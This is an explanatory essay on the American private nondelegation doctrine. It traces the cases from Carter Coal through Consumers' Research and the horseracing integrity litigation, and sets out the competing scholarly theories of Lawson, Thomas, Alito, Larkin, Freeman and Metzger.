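# Is There a Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine? The Scholarly Debate

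## What the courts have said about giving federal power to private parties

The private nondelegation doctrine is a rule of American constitutional law that bars the federal government from giving governmental power to a private person or organisation without supervising its use. Judges apply it when a statute gives a trade body or a corporation some part in writing or enforcing federal law. No clause of the Constitution states the rule explicitly. Legal scholars disagree about which clause it comes from, and about whether it exists separately from other constitutional limits. Gary Lawson and other originalists, who read the Constitution by the meaning it had when the country adopted it, argue that it bars granting governmental power to private parties. Jody Freeman and Gillian Metzger, scholars of administrative law, care more about whether anyone can hold the private body to account. Alexander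 Volokh thinks there is no separate doctrine. These scholars are all debating a short line of cases about coal, trains, telephone subsidies and horse racing.

### The ordinary doctrine and the private one

The opening sentences of the Constitution's first three articles, known as the Vesting Clauses, place legislative power in Congress, executive power in the President and judicial power in the courts. The Supreme Court derives the ordinary nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from transferring its legislative power to anyone else, from the first of these clauses. But Congress can't settle every detail of every programme, so the Court lets it leave discretion to an agency if the statute guides the agency's work with an "intelligible principle", a phrase from a 1928 case. The Court restated the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), saying that Congress must make clear the general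 policy the agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The test is easy to meet; the Court has upheld even a statute that told an official to set "fair and equitable" prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026).

The private doctrine concerns who receives the power, whereas the ordinary test concerns the instructions that come with it. Giving power to a private company might therefore violate the private doctrine even if the instructions are perfectly clear. The Supreme Court distinguished the two in *Consumers' Research*, saying that a law breaks the ordinary rule when it authorises an agency to legislate and the private one when it "allows non-governmental entities to govern."

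Three related rules come up constantly in the same lawsuits. The Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and a regulator who profits from harming the people it regulates can violate it. The Appointments Clause of Article II requires the President to appoint officers who exercise significant federal authority with the Senate's consent, although Congress may let the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint inferior officers. The state action doctrine determines when a nominally private body counts as government and must respect constitutional rights. For corporations the usual authority is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), in which the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the national passenger railway, as part of the government because Congress had created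 it by special law, for governmental objectives, and had kept permanent power for the government to appoint most of its directors.

### Coal, 1936 and 1940

The Supreme Court first hinted at a limit on giving federal power to private parties in 1935, when it struck down a statute that let the President turn industry groups' proposals into binding codes of fair competition. The government argued that the industry's involvement helped its case, but the Court thought that letting trade groups legislate would make matters worse.

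*Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* followed a year later. Congress had tied coal miners' minimum wages and maximum hours to agreements negotiated between the largest coal producers and mine workers, which also bound small producers who had no say in them. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to "private persons whose interests may be and often are adverse" to those of others in the business, rather than to a presumably disinterested official. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Court found a violation of the smaller producers' due process rights. The most famous sentence in the field is therefore about delegation, although the holding rests on due process, and Volokh later builds on this ambiguity.

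Congress then rewrote the coal statute so that regional boards of producers could propose minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, disapprove or modify them. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). It reasoned that Congress had not handed lawmaking to the industry, because the boards "function subordinately" to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over their activities.

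Later courts turned this description of one acceptable scheme into a general requirement, the subordination test. Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that a private body may exercise governmental power only if it works under an agency that oversees it and has authority over what it does. Making subordination necessary goes a little beyond *Adkins*, in which it was enough to save a statute. In the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), Chief Judge Sutton read the precedents as requiring at least subordination. He left open whether anything more might be necessary because the parties had not argued about it.

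Under this test, appeals courts have let private bodies do a good deal, including collect fees and draft regulations for an agency to adopt. The standard example is the securities industry, where private self-regulatory organisations such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) write rules for stockbrokers and discipline them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can rewrite the rules and review disciplinary decisions afresh.

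### Amtrak, 2013 and 2015

In the Amtrak case, the private body was the agency's partner rather than its assistant. Congress had given Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration joint power to write performance standards for passenger trains, and the trade association of the freight railroads, whose tracks Amtrak uses, sued. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, ruled for the railroads. It held that an intelligible principle can save a delegation to an agency but not a delegation of regulatory power to a private party. It also held that *Adkins* did not save the arrangement, because the agency could not overrule Amtrak on its own. The decision is the clearest judicial statement that the private doctrine is a separate rule, stricter than the one for delegations to agencies.

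The Supreme Court vacated the 2013 ruling in 2015, holding that Amtrak is a governmental body for separation-of-powers purposes too. The political branches had created Amtrak, controlled its board, defined its mission and, for practical purposes, set its budget. The case therefore involved no delegation to a private party. Justices Thomas and Alito wrote separately about private delegation, in opinions that the originalist scholars have since taken up. In 2026 Duncan called the 2013 reasoning "sound" and used its wording of the subordination test, on the ground that the Supreme Court had rejected only the premise that Amtrak was private.

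### The telephone fund, 2025

Ten years later the Supreme Court finally applied the doctrine to a body that everyone agreed was private. The case concerned the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every carrier that provides interstate service must pay into it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) works out the payments with a fraction called the contribution factor:

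contribution factor = the fund's projected expenses for the quarter ÷ all carriers' projected revenues for the quarter

Each carrier owes its projected revenue multiplied by that factor. For the first quarter of 2022 the factor was 25.2 per cent, so a carrier that expected $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million.

A private non-profit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company, runs the fund from day to day. Each quarter it projects the fund's expenses, adds up the revenue estimates that carriers send in, and passes both figures to the FCC. The FCC reviews the figures, revises them if needed, and publishes the factor. It then has fourteen days to make changes before the factor counts as approved. Consumers' Research, which brought the challenge, objected that the company was in reality setting the charge.

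Justice Kagan wrote for a majority of six. The majority treated *Carter Coal* and *Adkins* as opposite ends of the range and asked which the fund more closely resembled. It first looked at the relationship as a whole. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget, the company must act consistently with the FCC's rules and directives, and anyone aggrieved by the company's actions can ask the FCC to decide the matter afresh. The company makes no policy and was "just doing arithmetic," in the majority's words, which Duncan quotes. The majority then turned to the contribution factor and found that the FCC decides it after the company makes a recommendation.

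The challengers replied that the FCC merely rubber-stamps the company's numbers. The majority saw no need to find out whether this was true. In the passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the majority said it was enough that a private party's advice could take effect only with the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given." The company's projections oblige nobody to pay anything until the FCC adopts them. Even if the FCC agrees every quarter, it makes the decision each time and could decide differently. On this view, the company is subordinate because the FCC holds the power to decide, and a court need not measure how much thought the agency puts into using that power. The test is therefore easy to apply, and also easy to satisfy, since the FCC can approve a factor by taking no action for two weeks.

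The Fifth Circuit had struck down the scheme on the theory that Congress's broad grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private company were unconstitutional in combination, even if neither was alone. The majority rejected that theory too. It reasoned that the two doctrines guard against different wrongs, so a scheme that violates neither is not unconstitutional merely because it comes close to violating both. Justice Jackson joined the majority but wrote a concurrence doubting that the private nondelegation doctrine is an independent doctrine. Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito.

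### The horseracing statute

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 (HISA) is a harder case than a company that adds up figures, and it is the best example for testing the scholarly positions. Before HISA, thirty-eight separate state regimes governed horseracing. Congress replaced them, for thoroughbreds, with national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. It gave the work to a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (the Authority), overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A private nominating committee fills the nine seats on the Authority's board, five with people from outside the horse industry and four with people from within it. The government appoints none of them. Fees on the industry pay for the whole operation. Anyone who wants to own, train or ride a covered horse must register and agree to follow the Authority's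 rules.

The Authority drafts the rules and the FTC publishes them for comment. The FTC then has sixty days to approve or disapprove a rule, and it must approve one that is consistent with the statute and the rules already in force. At first the FTC could do nothing more, and when members of the public objected to a rule about horseshoes, it told them that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit held the statute unconstitutional because the FTC lacked that power. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have all since accepted that the amendment cured the rulemaking half of the statute, even though the Authority still writes the rules.

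Enforcement works differently. The Authority may investigate, issue subpoenas, impose fines and suspensions, and sue in federal court. In doping and medication cases, it must contract out enforcement, and the contractor is another private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit (HIWU). *Off to the Races* (2026), an overview of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes the process. HIWU takes blood and urine samples, sometimes without notice, and charges the trainer if a horse tests positive, even without evidence that the trainer knew of the substance. The trainer may accept the charge or go to arbitration. The next steps are a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases within an agency, possible review by the FTC, and an appeal to a federal court.

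| Task | Who acts first | When the FTC can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | The Authority | Before a rule takes effect, and at any time afterwards |
| Investigations, subpoenas, searches | The Authority, or HIWU in doping cases | The statute gives it no step; courts disagree on whether it can add one by rule |
| Charges, fines, suspensions | The Authority, or HIWU in doping cases | After the sanction, once an administrative law judge has reviewed it |
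| Lawsuits for injunctions | The Authority | The statute gives it no step; courts disagree on whether it can add one by rule |

### How the appeals courts divided

In June 2025, three days after *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court vacated three appeals court judgments on HISA and told the courts to reconsider the cases in light of that decision. The Sixth Circuit upheld the enforcement provisions again in December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit struck them down again in June 2026. Both courts applied the subordination test in nearly the same words. Both cases were facial challenges, in which the challenger must show that the law would be invalid in all circumstances.

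The coal cases were about making rules. Duncan first extended the test to enforcement, reasoning that investigating, searching, fining and suing are executive functions, and that the doctrine forbids unsupervised grants of executive power as much as legislative power. The Sixth Circuit did not dispute that the test applies, but the courts disagreed about whether the FTC's supervision satisfies it.

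One disagreement is about the timing of review. The Sixth Circuit thought review after the Authority has acted was sufficient, at least for a facial challenge. Anyone the Authority penalises can get a fresh decision from an administrative law judge and then seek one from the FTC, and either may suspend the penalty in the meantime. Sutton gave the example of a jockey caught on film whipping a horse too hard. Such a case requires no subpoena, and the only question is the size of the penalty, on which the FTC can make the final decision.

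Duncan answered that by then the private body has already enforced the law. He described one case in which three of the Authority's investigators came to a woman's home with notice of a doping charge and, by her account, questioned her coercively in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. A $55,000 fine and a four-year ban followed. She settled, so the FTC never ruled. Duncan also imagined a city that lets private car enthusiasts clock drivers with their own radar guns, pull them over and ticket them, subject to review by the police department and the mayor. He thought anyone would say that the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit.

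The Fifth Circuit has the stronger argument on timing. Sutton wrote that no sanction goes into "final effect" without the FTC's approval, but that claim depends on the word "final", because a HISA penalty takes effect immediately unless someone suspends it. The telephone company's projections had no effect until the FCC acted. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit treated a similar delay between sanction and agency review as decisive, holding that FINRA could not summarily expel a firm from the securities industry before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. Sutton responded that *Alpine* concerned one firm's actual expulsion, and that a horseman in the same position could bring the same kind of case.

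The other disagreement is about powers that the FTC has not used. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that because the FTC can add to and modify the Authority's rules, it can also write rules about enforcement. The FTC could raise the burden of proof, order the Authority to drop a particular investigation, or require permission before any enforcement action. The Authority itself had proposed a similar rule in September 2025, under which it would need the FTC's approval to issue a subpoena or file a civil suit. It made no difference to Sutton whether the FTC supervised strictly or laxly, which fits well with "regardless of how freely given."

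Duncan replied that such rules would rewrite the statute. HISA directs the FTC, the Authority and HIWU to enforce it "each within the scope of their powers and responsibilities," and an agency can't change how Congress divided the work. Congress put the FTC in charge when it wanted to, as with deceptive practices in the sale of horses, where the Authority may only recommend that the FTC act. Sutton instead read that provision as a sign that the FTC needs no help with unfair trade practices, which are its ordinary business, and added that courts should prefer a reading that keeps a statute constitutional. Duncan's position is vulnerable because, in the rulemaking half of his opinion, he relied on the FTC's power to make rules to close a gap, accepting that the agency could postpone a new rule's effective date until it had finished its review. He distinguished a rule about how the Authority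 conducts a search, which still leaves the Authority conducting it, from a rule requiring the FTC to approve each search, which would move a power from where Congress had put it.

This second dispute is mostly about what HISA means, and only slightly about the Constitution. If the FTC can require its own approval for every subpoena, the Authority looks much like the coal boards the Supreme Court upheld in 1940. Otherwise, it more closely resembles the coal producers whose regulatory power the Court struck down in 1936, though it lacks their direct stake in the outcome.

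The Authority's position is weakest on its power to sue. HISA lets it seek an injunction in federal court without FTC approval beforehand or review afterward. Duncan contrasted this with FINRA, which cannot bring such suits. The SEC brings them, and it can also take over enforcement from FINRA or remove members of its board. The Sixth Circuit declined to rule on the Authority's power to sue because the Authority had never used it and the challengers had attacked the enforcement provisions as a whole. Sutton did remark that private enforcement is not suspect in itself, since private detectives and privately hired prosecutors have a long history in the United States.

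The Fifth Circuit also had to decide whether the Authority is private. One plaintiff, a racetrack company, argued that the Authority's directors are improperly appointed federal officers. The horsemen's associations on the same side of the case called that claim "fundamentally incompatible" with their own, which assumed a private Authority. Duncan applied *Lebron* and found the Authority private because its founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before HISA passed and the government picks none of its directors. The racetrack company objected that Congress could then avoid the Appointments Clause by giving all executive power to an existing corporation. Duncan replied that the private nondelegation doctrine prevents this. Anyone who doubts that the doctrine adds anything to other constitutional limits has to address that reply. Duncan also rejected the due process claim, since HISA has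 rules against conflicts of interest and the horsemen had not proved any self-dealing. The court therefore struck down the enforcement provisions on private nondelegation grounds alone.

The Supreme Court may settle the matter. On 15 May 2026, Oklahoma and its allies petitioned for review of the Sixth Circuit's decision, according to the docket of *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The federal government's response, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), describes the Authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC, language close to that of *Adkins*. The government has also asked the Court to review its loss in the Fifth Circuit, arguing among other things that Duncan misread the FTC's power to oversee the Authority. The Congressional Research Service listed the petitions as pending on 8 September 2026. The Eighth Circuit upheld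 the enforcement provisions over a partial dissent in 2024, but the Supreme Court vacated that judgment, and the Eighth Circuit had issued no new decision when FBT Gibbons surveyed the litigation in July 2026. By then the Fifth Circuit had put its own ruling on hold, so HISA remained in force in Texas and Mississippi, though not in Louisiana, where separate litigation had blocked it.

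## The argument that the Constitution bars private delegation

In his first opinion on horseracing, in 2022, Duncan called it a "cardinal constitutional principle" that only the federal government may wield federal power. Volokh (2023), in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, quotes the phrase as an example of what nearly every judge assumes. Precedent alone gives the principle weak support, because the Supreme Court last struck down a private delegation in 1936. Originalists have therefore tried to derive it from the Constitution itself.

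### Lawson and the law of agency

Gary Lawson has worked on deriving the rule since the 1990s. In *Delegation and the Constitution*, he started from John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that legislators can't transfer their authority to make laws "and place it in other hands." Locke reasoned that legislators hold only a power that the people delegated to them. For years, including in *Delegation and Original Meaning* (2002), Lawson argued for the rule without relying on private law. Another originalist, Robert Natelson, then persuaded him that the rule rested on the eighteenth-century law of agency.

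Lawson and Guy Seidman worked out this idea in *A Great Power of Attorney* (2017). They read the Constitution as what Law & Liberty's *Getting to the Essence of the 1787 Document*, a review of the book, calls a fiduciary document: a legal instrument that empowers one person to act on another's behalf. Applied to private recipients, the argument runs as follows:

1. The people gave certain listed powers to Congress, the President and the courts.
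2. An agent who holds discretionary power for someone else may not pass it on without permission.
3. The Constitution gives no permission to pass it on to private persons.
4. Any statute that does so is therefore void.

Larkin (2019), in *Regrounding the Private Delegation Doctrine*, rejects a possible objection to the first step, that because the people are the source of all governmental power, a law empowering private citizens merely returns some of it to them. The text after "We the People" sets up institutions whose members answer to the public, directly or through whoever appointed them. A trade association also includes only a few of the people, and the rest never chose it.

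The argument depends mostly on its second step. Volokh (2015), in *The Shadow Debate over Private Nondelegation*, asks why Congress should be unable to transfer a power "vested" in it, when people routinely transfer vested stock options. One answer, from agency law, is that a shareholder owns the options, while an agent holds power in trust for a principal who chose him for his ability and honesty, which a stranger might lack. Lawson thinks ordinary readers in the 1780s would have understood this, because sudden deaths, slow communication and a shortage of lawyers meant that almost everyone dealt with executors, guardians or stewards.

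Lawson concedes in *The Fiduciary Social Contract* (2021) that the Constitution is a fiduciary instrument only "partly, or analogically", since it binds people who never signed it. The legal scholar John Mikhail has asked whether a corporate charter would be a better model, and a charter might come with different background rules about delegation.

The argument's third step is questionable because the old rule against subdelegation was only a presumption. Lawson lists three exceptions: an agent could pass on discretion if the document said so, custom allowed it, or the job required it. Custom could also change what an agent was allowed to do himself. An English case of 1701 held that a factor, a merchant's agent abroad, normally had to sell for cash but could sell on credit where that was customary in the trade.

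Lawson's theory covers private delegations as one case of a general rule. In *I’m Leavin’ It (All) Up to You*, Lawson writes of limits on giving discretion to "other actors", who include federal agencies as well as corporations. *The Fiduciary Social Contract* is mainly about agencies. The theory does not cover work that involves no discretion, such as the telephone company's arithmetic.

A defender of a categorical bar on private delegation must therefore also show either that none of the three exceptions can ever permit delegation to a private person, or that private people are ineligible to hold federal power even if Congress intends them to. Agency law does not easily support either claim, because it allowed merchants and landowners to appoint substitutes who were themselves private people.

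### Thomas and Alito

In the U.S. Supreme Court's 2015 Amtrak case, *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads*, Justice Thomas argued that private parties are ineligible to exercise governmental power. He admitted that no clause expressly forbids it. But he read the three Vesting Clauses as exclusive, so that only the branch holding legislative, executive or judicial power may perform a task that requires that power. A private company is not Congress, the President, one of the President's agents, or a court, so in his view it can't perform such a task even if Congress gives it an intelligible principle to follow.

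This closes the gap in Lawson's argument, but the resulting rule covers public bodies as well as private ones. Thomas called the private nondelegation doctrine "merely one application" of a bar on giving power to any ineligible body. He thought the majority's finding that Amtrak was governmental settled very little, because a government corporation that isn't Congress can't legislate either.

His argument also depends on whether the task requires governmental power and whether the recipient is the President's agent. On the first question, Thomas defined the core of legislative power as making generally applicable rules of private conduct, and traced the idea through English history. Parliament gave Henry VIII's proclamations the force of statute in 1539 and took the power back within a decade. In 1611 the judge Edward Coke wrote that the King could not create a new offence by proclamation.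 On the second question, Thomas treated appointment and removal as the main evidence of presidential control, with other constitutional requirements also relevant. A nominally private body under enough control might then qualify to exercise executive power, so even his categorical rule depends partly on the degree of control.

Justice Alito began from the idea that people must be able to tell who governs them. The Constitution requires federal officers to swear an oath to support it and the President to give them a commission, the formal document of office. Alito thought these requirements set officials apart from ordinary citizens, and he saw good reason to think that someone who hasn't sworn the oath cannot exercise significant federal authority. He noted that the first statute Congress passed was about oaths. The Appointments Clause also makes officers responsible to the President, who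 is responsible to the voters.

Alito applied this to the arbitration provision of the Amtrak statute. If Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration could not agree on standards for trains, a third agency could appoint an arbitrator whose decision would bind them both. Alito thought the law was unconstitutional if that arbitrator could be a private person. It didn't matter that nobody had used the provision, because the threat of arbitration was meant to push the two sides to compromise.

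He also explained why he would apply a stricter rule to private bodies than to agencies. Courts tolerate agency rules partly because the executive has its own power, and exercising it can look a lot like making law. Private bodies have no such power, and for them, he wrote, "there is not even a fig leaf of constitutional justification." This is a better basis for a separate rule on private delegation than anything in Lawson or Thomas. The argument from oaths and appointments is weaker, since a private person can take an oath and be appointed by the President. That argument applies to people who exercise power without holding office, rather than to private parties as such, a distinction Volokh emphasizes.

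### Larkin's different clause

Paul Larkin, of the Heritage Foundation, reaches a similar conclusion but rejects this argument. He writes that private delegation is unconstitutional "not because it violates Article I, II, or III", and relies instead on the Due Process Clause. His argument draws on the clause's origins rather than its usual concern with biased decision-makers. He traces it to Article 39 of Magna Carta (1215), in which King John promised not to imprison or dispossess free men except by the judgment of their peers or "the law of the land." Larkin argues that Congress can't escape the Constitution by giving its power to someone whom the Constitution doesn't bind, just as the barons would hardly have let John escape his promise by lending his powers to a friend who had made none.

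This theory fits the early cases better than the Vesting Clauses do. *Carter Coal* relied on two decisions about city ordinances, and the federal Vesting Clauses don't apply to cities. In *Eubank v. City of Richmond* (1912), the owners of two-thirds of the property on a street could set a building line that bound their neighbours. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), neighbours could block the expansion of a home for the elderly poor. The Supreme Court held that both ordinances violated due process, because the owners could act selfishly or on a whim and the person they harmed had no remedy.

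Larkin's theory, however, supports a ban only on private power that nobody can challenge. If the danger is escape from legal restraint, a delegation that leaves the restraints in place should be acceptable. Larkin himself says that even an official's perfunctory approval identifies who is responsible and brings constitutional protections into play. The state action doctrine may do the same by treating the private body as government.

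### The founding-era evidence

The originalist case also depends on the founding generation having believed in some kind of nondelegation rule. Mortenson and Bagley (2021) deny this in *Delegation at the Founding*, writing that the Constitution's original public meaning "did not include anything like the modern nondelegation doctrine" (quoted in Gordon 2023). They point to dozens of early statutes that let executive officials and judges make binding rules with little guidance. A 1794 statute, for instance, let the President impose an embargo on shipping whenever he thought public safety required it. Thomas had already argued that this statute was different because it concerned foreign relations.

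Wurman, in *Nondelegation at the Founding*, replies that the founders did believe Congress could not delegate legislative power, and that Congress could not give the executive discretion over "important subjects" and did not do so. The phrase comes from Chief Justice Marshall, who in 1825 distinguished such subjects from those of "less interest", where Congress could leave others to fill in the details. On Wurman's account, early politicians argued about how to apply the rule, not about whether there was one. Lawson's favourite example is an early debate over whether Congress could let executive officials choose the routes of post roads. Objecting to this would have made little sense if everyone had thought Congress could delegate without limit, but the debate doesn't show that the objectors were right, or that judges were supposed to enforce their view.

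This debate does not settle whether Congress may delegate to private parties, because the early statutes in dispute gave power to officials. If Mortenson and Bagley are right, Lawson's second step fails as a rule about Congress, but Alito could still argue that a company lacks the executive power needed to carry out a statute. If Wurman is right, the limit on delegation depends on the importance of the subject, and Congress could apparently leave minor matters to a company as well as to an agency. Neither result shows that the founders objected to private recipients in particular, which supporters of a categorical bar would need to show.

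### Privateers, informers, banks and tobacco

The founders' own use of private parties is awkward for that bar, and three familiar examples correspond to Lawson's three exceptions.

Privateers were private shipowners whom a government licensed to capture enemy vessels. Article I expressly lets Congress grant these licences, called "Letters of Marque and Reprisal", so the Constitution itself authorises this subdelegation. A defender of the bar can argue that the clause implies a general prohibition, since it would have been unnecessary if Congress could empower private persons anyway. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the clause also establishes that the power belongs to Congress rather than the President or the states. An Independence Institute commentary argues that originalists should study the history of each power separately to learn how much delegation it allows.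 Privateering supports that advice, because it shows that the founders accepted private force in one setting but reveals little about the others.

Informers' suits fit the exception for custom. The First Congress passed statutes that let a private person sue someone who had broken federal law and keep part of the penalty, a practice long familiar in England. Alito acknowledged that modern citizen suits raise hard questions about executive power, but thought them "nothing compared to delegated power to create new law." Informers' suits are harder for Thomas's version to explain. If suing to enforce a public penalty requires executive power, his exclusive reading of Article II would make unconstitutional a practice that the First Congress authorized, and if it doesn't, the bar doesn't cover some law enforcement.

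Congress chartered the Bank of the United States in 1791, with private investors holding four-fifths of the stock. The Bank kept federal deposits and issued notes that people could use to pay federal taxes. In 1819, the Supreme Court upheld its successor under the Necessary and Proper Clause as a legitimate means of carrying out Congress's listed powers. An originalist can fairly distinguish the Bank from private regulators because it did business for the government without writing rules for anyone else's conduct. As Volokh notes, the Court has also placed the national banks in the same tradition of government-created corporations as Amtrak, so they may never have been wholly private.

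*Currin v. Wallace* (1939) is harder to explain away, because it did involve regulation. The Tobacco Inspection Act of 1935 let the Secretary of Agriculture designate a tobacco market only if two-thirds of the growers voted in favour. After that, nobody could sell tobacco there until an inspector had certified it. The growers wrote none of the rules, but they had what Volokh calls an "on-off switch", and their vote could bind the minority who disagreed. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, reasoning that deciding whether and when a rule takes effect is not an exercise of legislative power.

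Congress had long made laws whose operation depended on a later event, such as a President's finding that France had stopped interfering with American shipping. Thomas accepts such laws if the event is a fact. In his view, a vote by growers is a policy judgment and so requires legislative power. He called *Currin* "discredited" because the Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress could not veto an executive decision by itself. The comparison is less close than he suggested, because *Chadha* concerned a part of Congress that was trying to avoid the Constitution's procedure for making law, and that procedure does not govern tobacco growers. Thomas was also writing only for himself. If *Currin* stands, private parties may sometimes decide whether federal regulation applies, and the Constitution can at most bar them from deciding the content of the regulation.

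### What the argument means for horseracing

HISA's rulemaking fails Thomas's test. National rules about what a trainer may give a horse are generally applicable rules of private conduct, so under that test only Congress can make them. The 2022 amendment, which satisfied three appeals courts, wouldn't change the result, because the FTC isn't Congress either. As Volokh points out, the test would therefore also bar federal agencies from making such rules.

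Alito's version is more favorable to the statute. He wrote that nothing final should appear in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, unless a presidential appointee has "at least signed off on it." The FTC's commissioners, who are presidential appointees, sign off on every rule.

Lawson distinguishes taking an expert's advice from handing over the decision. A draft rule is advice if the FTC is free to refuse it. The FTC must approve consistent drafts, so they are more than advice, although its power to modify rules restores much of its freedom. If a court finds that the Authority holds discretion, necessity would be a weak justification, since Congress could have told the FTC to write the rules itself. Lawson also thinks a fiduciary should ask whether the chosen experts will use their expertise or hide other goals behind it, which is a reasonable question about a board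 that includes people from the industry.

Enforcement differs because investigating and punishing are executive tasks even on a modest view of executive power. The President neither appoints nor removes the Authority's directors, so they are not his agents by Thomas's main measures of control. The FTC's review of penalties gives the government some control over outcomes, but hardly any over the people who bring the charges. The penalties are easier to defend on Larkin's theory, since a trainer can challenge one, eventually in court. The searches are more troubling because Duncan found the Authority private under *Lebron*. Unless another branch of the state action doctrine applies, its investigators could search a barn without the constitutional limits that bind federal agents.

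The Authority's power to sue looks worst under the subordination test, but it has closer historical precedents than its power to punish. Private people have sued to enforce federal law since 1789, though informers sought fixed penalties rather than injunctions, and they had to convince a court before anyone paid. The Authority can fine and suspend a trainer before any court has heard the case. The nearest founding-era parallel is the privateer, who seized a ship first and went to court afterwards, but the Constitution expressly provided for privateering.

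## Freeman and Metzger: private power judged by its accountability

Private bodies already exercise a great deal of public power in the United States, and Freeman (2000), in *The Private Role in Public Governance*, started from that fact rather than from the constitutional text. Companies, professional associations and non-profit groups write standards, deliver benefits, monitor compliance and help to enforce regulations. Administrative lawyers had mostly ignored this. They worried about limiting the discretion of unelected agencies, and tended to treat private influence as making that problem worse.

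### Freeman's account of governance

Freeman proposed thinking of government as "a set of negotiated relationships". Agencies and private bodies bargain over what a policy should be, how to carry it out and how to enforce it, and no single body controls the process. She drew on two schools of thought that usually disagree. Critical legal scholars argue that private power depends on the state, because the law creates and enforces property and contracts. Public choice theorists argue that officials pursue private interests of their own. Freeman thinks both are right, so nothing is purely private or purely public.

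Freeman's description makes it hard to defend a rule that depends on whether the recipient of power is private. If an agency adopts a rule that an industry drafted, we learn little from the public label about who shaped it. Volokh also thinks the label should not decide the matter, though for different reasons. But Freeman's description doesn't by itself refute the originalists. Even if public and private influence mix in practice, the Constitution may still require an official to make the final decision, which is roughly Alito's position.

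Freeman treats the nondelegation doctrine as one of several traditional constraints on private power, alongside the state action doctrine, procedural statutes and private law. She argues that lawyers concentrate too much on formal accountability to Congress, the President and the courts. She prefers what she calls "aggregate" accountability, a mix of formal and informal checks from government supervision, independent third parties and the regulated bodies themselves. Contracts are especially useful because an agency can write public obligations into them. In *Extending Public Accountability Through Privatization* (2006), Freeman goes further and suggests that private firms may increasingly commit themselves to public goals in return for lucrative government work.

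Nursing homes are one of Freeman's case studies. Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes, pays private homes to look after its patients. Competition protects these patients poorly, because moving is traumatic for old and frail people. Constitutional rights would secure a hearing before a home evicted someone, but would do little to improve the quality of care, which Freeman regards as the real issue. She therefore sees value in detailed contract terms and close government supervision.

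Checks can be layered, as they are for hospitals. A private accrediting body inspects them, and its approval makes a hospital eligible for payment under Medicare, the federal health programme for older and disabled people. The government reviews the accreditor's standards each year instead of each decision. This may keep general standards up, but it does little to help a patient with a complaint about one hospital.

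### What the state action doctrine misses

Metzger (2003), in *Privatization as Delegation*, agrees that contracts and regulations often protect people better than constitutional law does. But she worries that governments can choose whether to adopt such protections, and may not do so when a programme serves people with little political influence. When she wrote, private insurers ordinarily had fourteen days to process an appeal from a Medicare patient but up to forty-five days for one from a Medicaid patient, a gap she attributes partly to a wish to leave the states some flexibility. Because these protections are optional, she wants a constitutional minimum, which she calls constitutional accountability. It requires that people harmed by government power be able to enforce constitutional limits on it, ultimately in court. This is different from accountability to voters and from ensuring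 that a programme works well.

Courts mainly rely on the state action doctrine to keep private bodies within those limits. Metzger thinks it fails because judges usually look for government involvement in the particular act challenged. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), nursing homes decided that certain Medicaid patients no longer needed skilled care, and the patients then had to move or lose their benefits. The Supreme Court found no state action because the decisions rested on private medical judgement under standards the state had not set. Metzger instead emphasizes that the homes controlled access to a public benefit.

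She concludes that the doctrine "arguably gets matters exactly backwards." A private body with wide discretion over a public programme is unlikely to count as government, even though that discretion makes abuse possible. A closely supervised body is more likely to count, even though people could sue the officials who supervise it. A government that wants to avoid constitutional claims therefore has a reason to hand over a programme and stay out of its daily running.

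### The two-step test

Metzger would have courts examine the grant of power instead. They would first decide whether the private body acts on the government's behalf, particularly towards third parties. She takes her criteria from agency law, under which both sides must agree that one will act for the other, and the principal must keep a right to control the agent, whether or not it uses that right. Lawson also relies on agency law, but he treats Congress as an agent that may not pass its power on, while Metzger treats the government as a principal that must answer for the agents it appoints.

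In Metzger's view, an agency relationship is enough to trigger closer scrutiny, but a court may also apply that scrutiny where a private body holds plainly governmental power without being anyone's agent. Her example is *Currin*, where tobacco growers voted for their own profit and without government control.

The second step is to decide whether the people affected have an adequate way to enforce constitutional limits. An agency could hear their complaints, and a court could review its decisions. A statute could let them sue the private body for breaking rules that match constitutional rights, or ordinary tort law might provide an adequate remedy. A real choice among competing providers can also be enough, since no provider then controls access to the benefit. Alternatively, the government can grant so little power that its use could not violate the Constitution. The power given to the tobacco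 growers passes the test for this last reason, because Congress was free to let them vote selfishly and they had no say over the content of the rules.

If no such protection exists, the court would normally strike down the delegation and leave the government to repair it. It would rarely apply the Constitution directly to the private body. Metzger would have courts do so for private prisons, where guards have such pervasive power over inmates that a complaints system could not control it.

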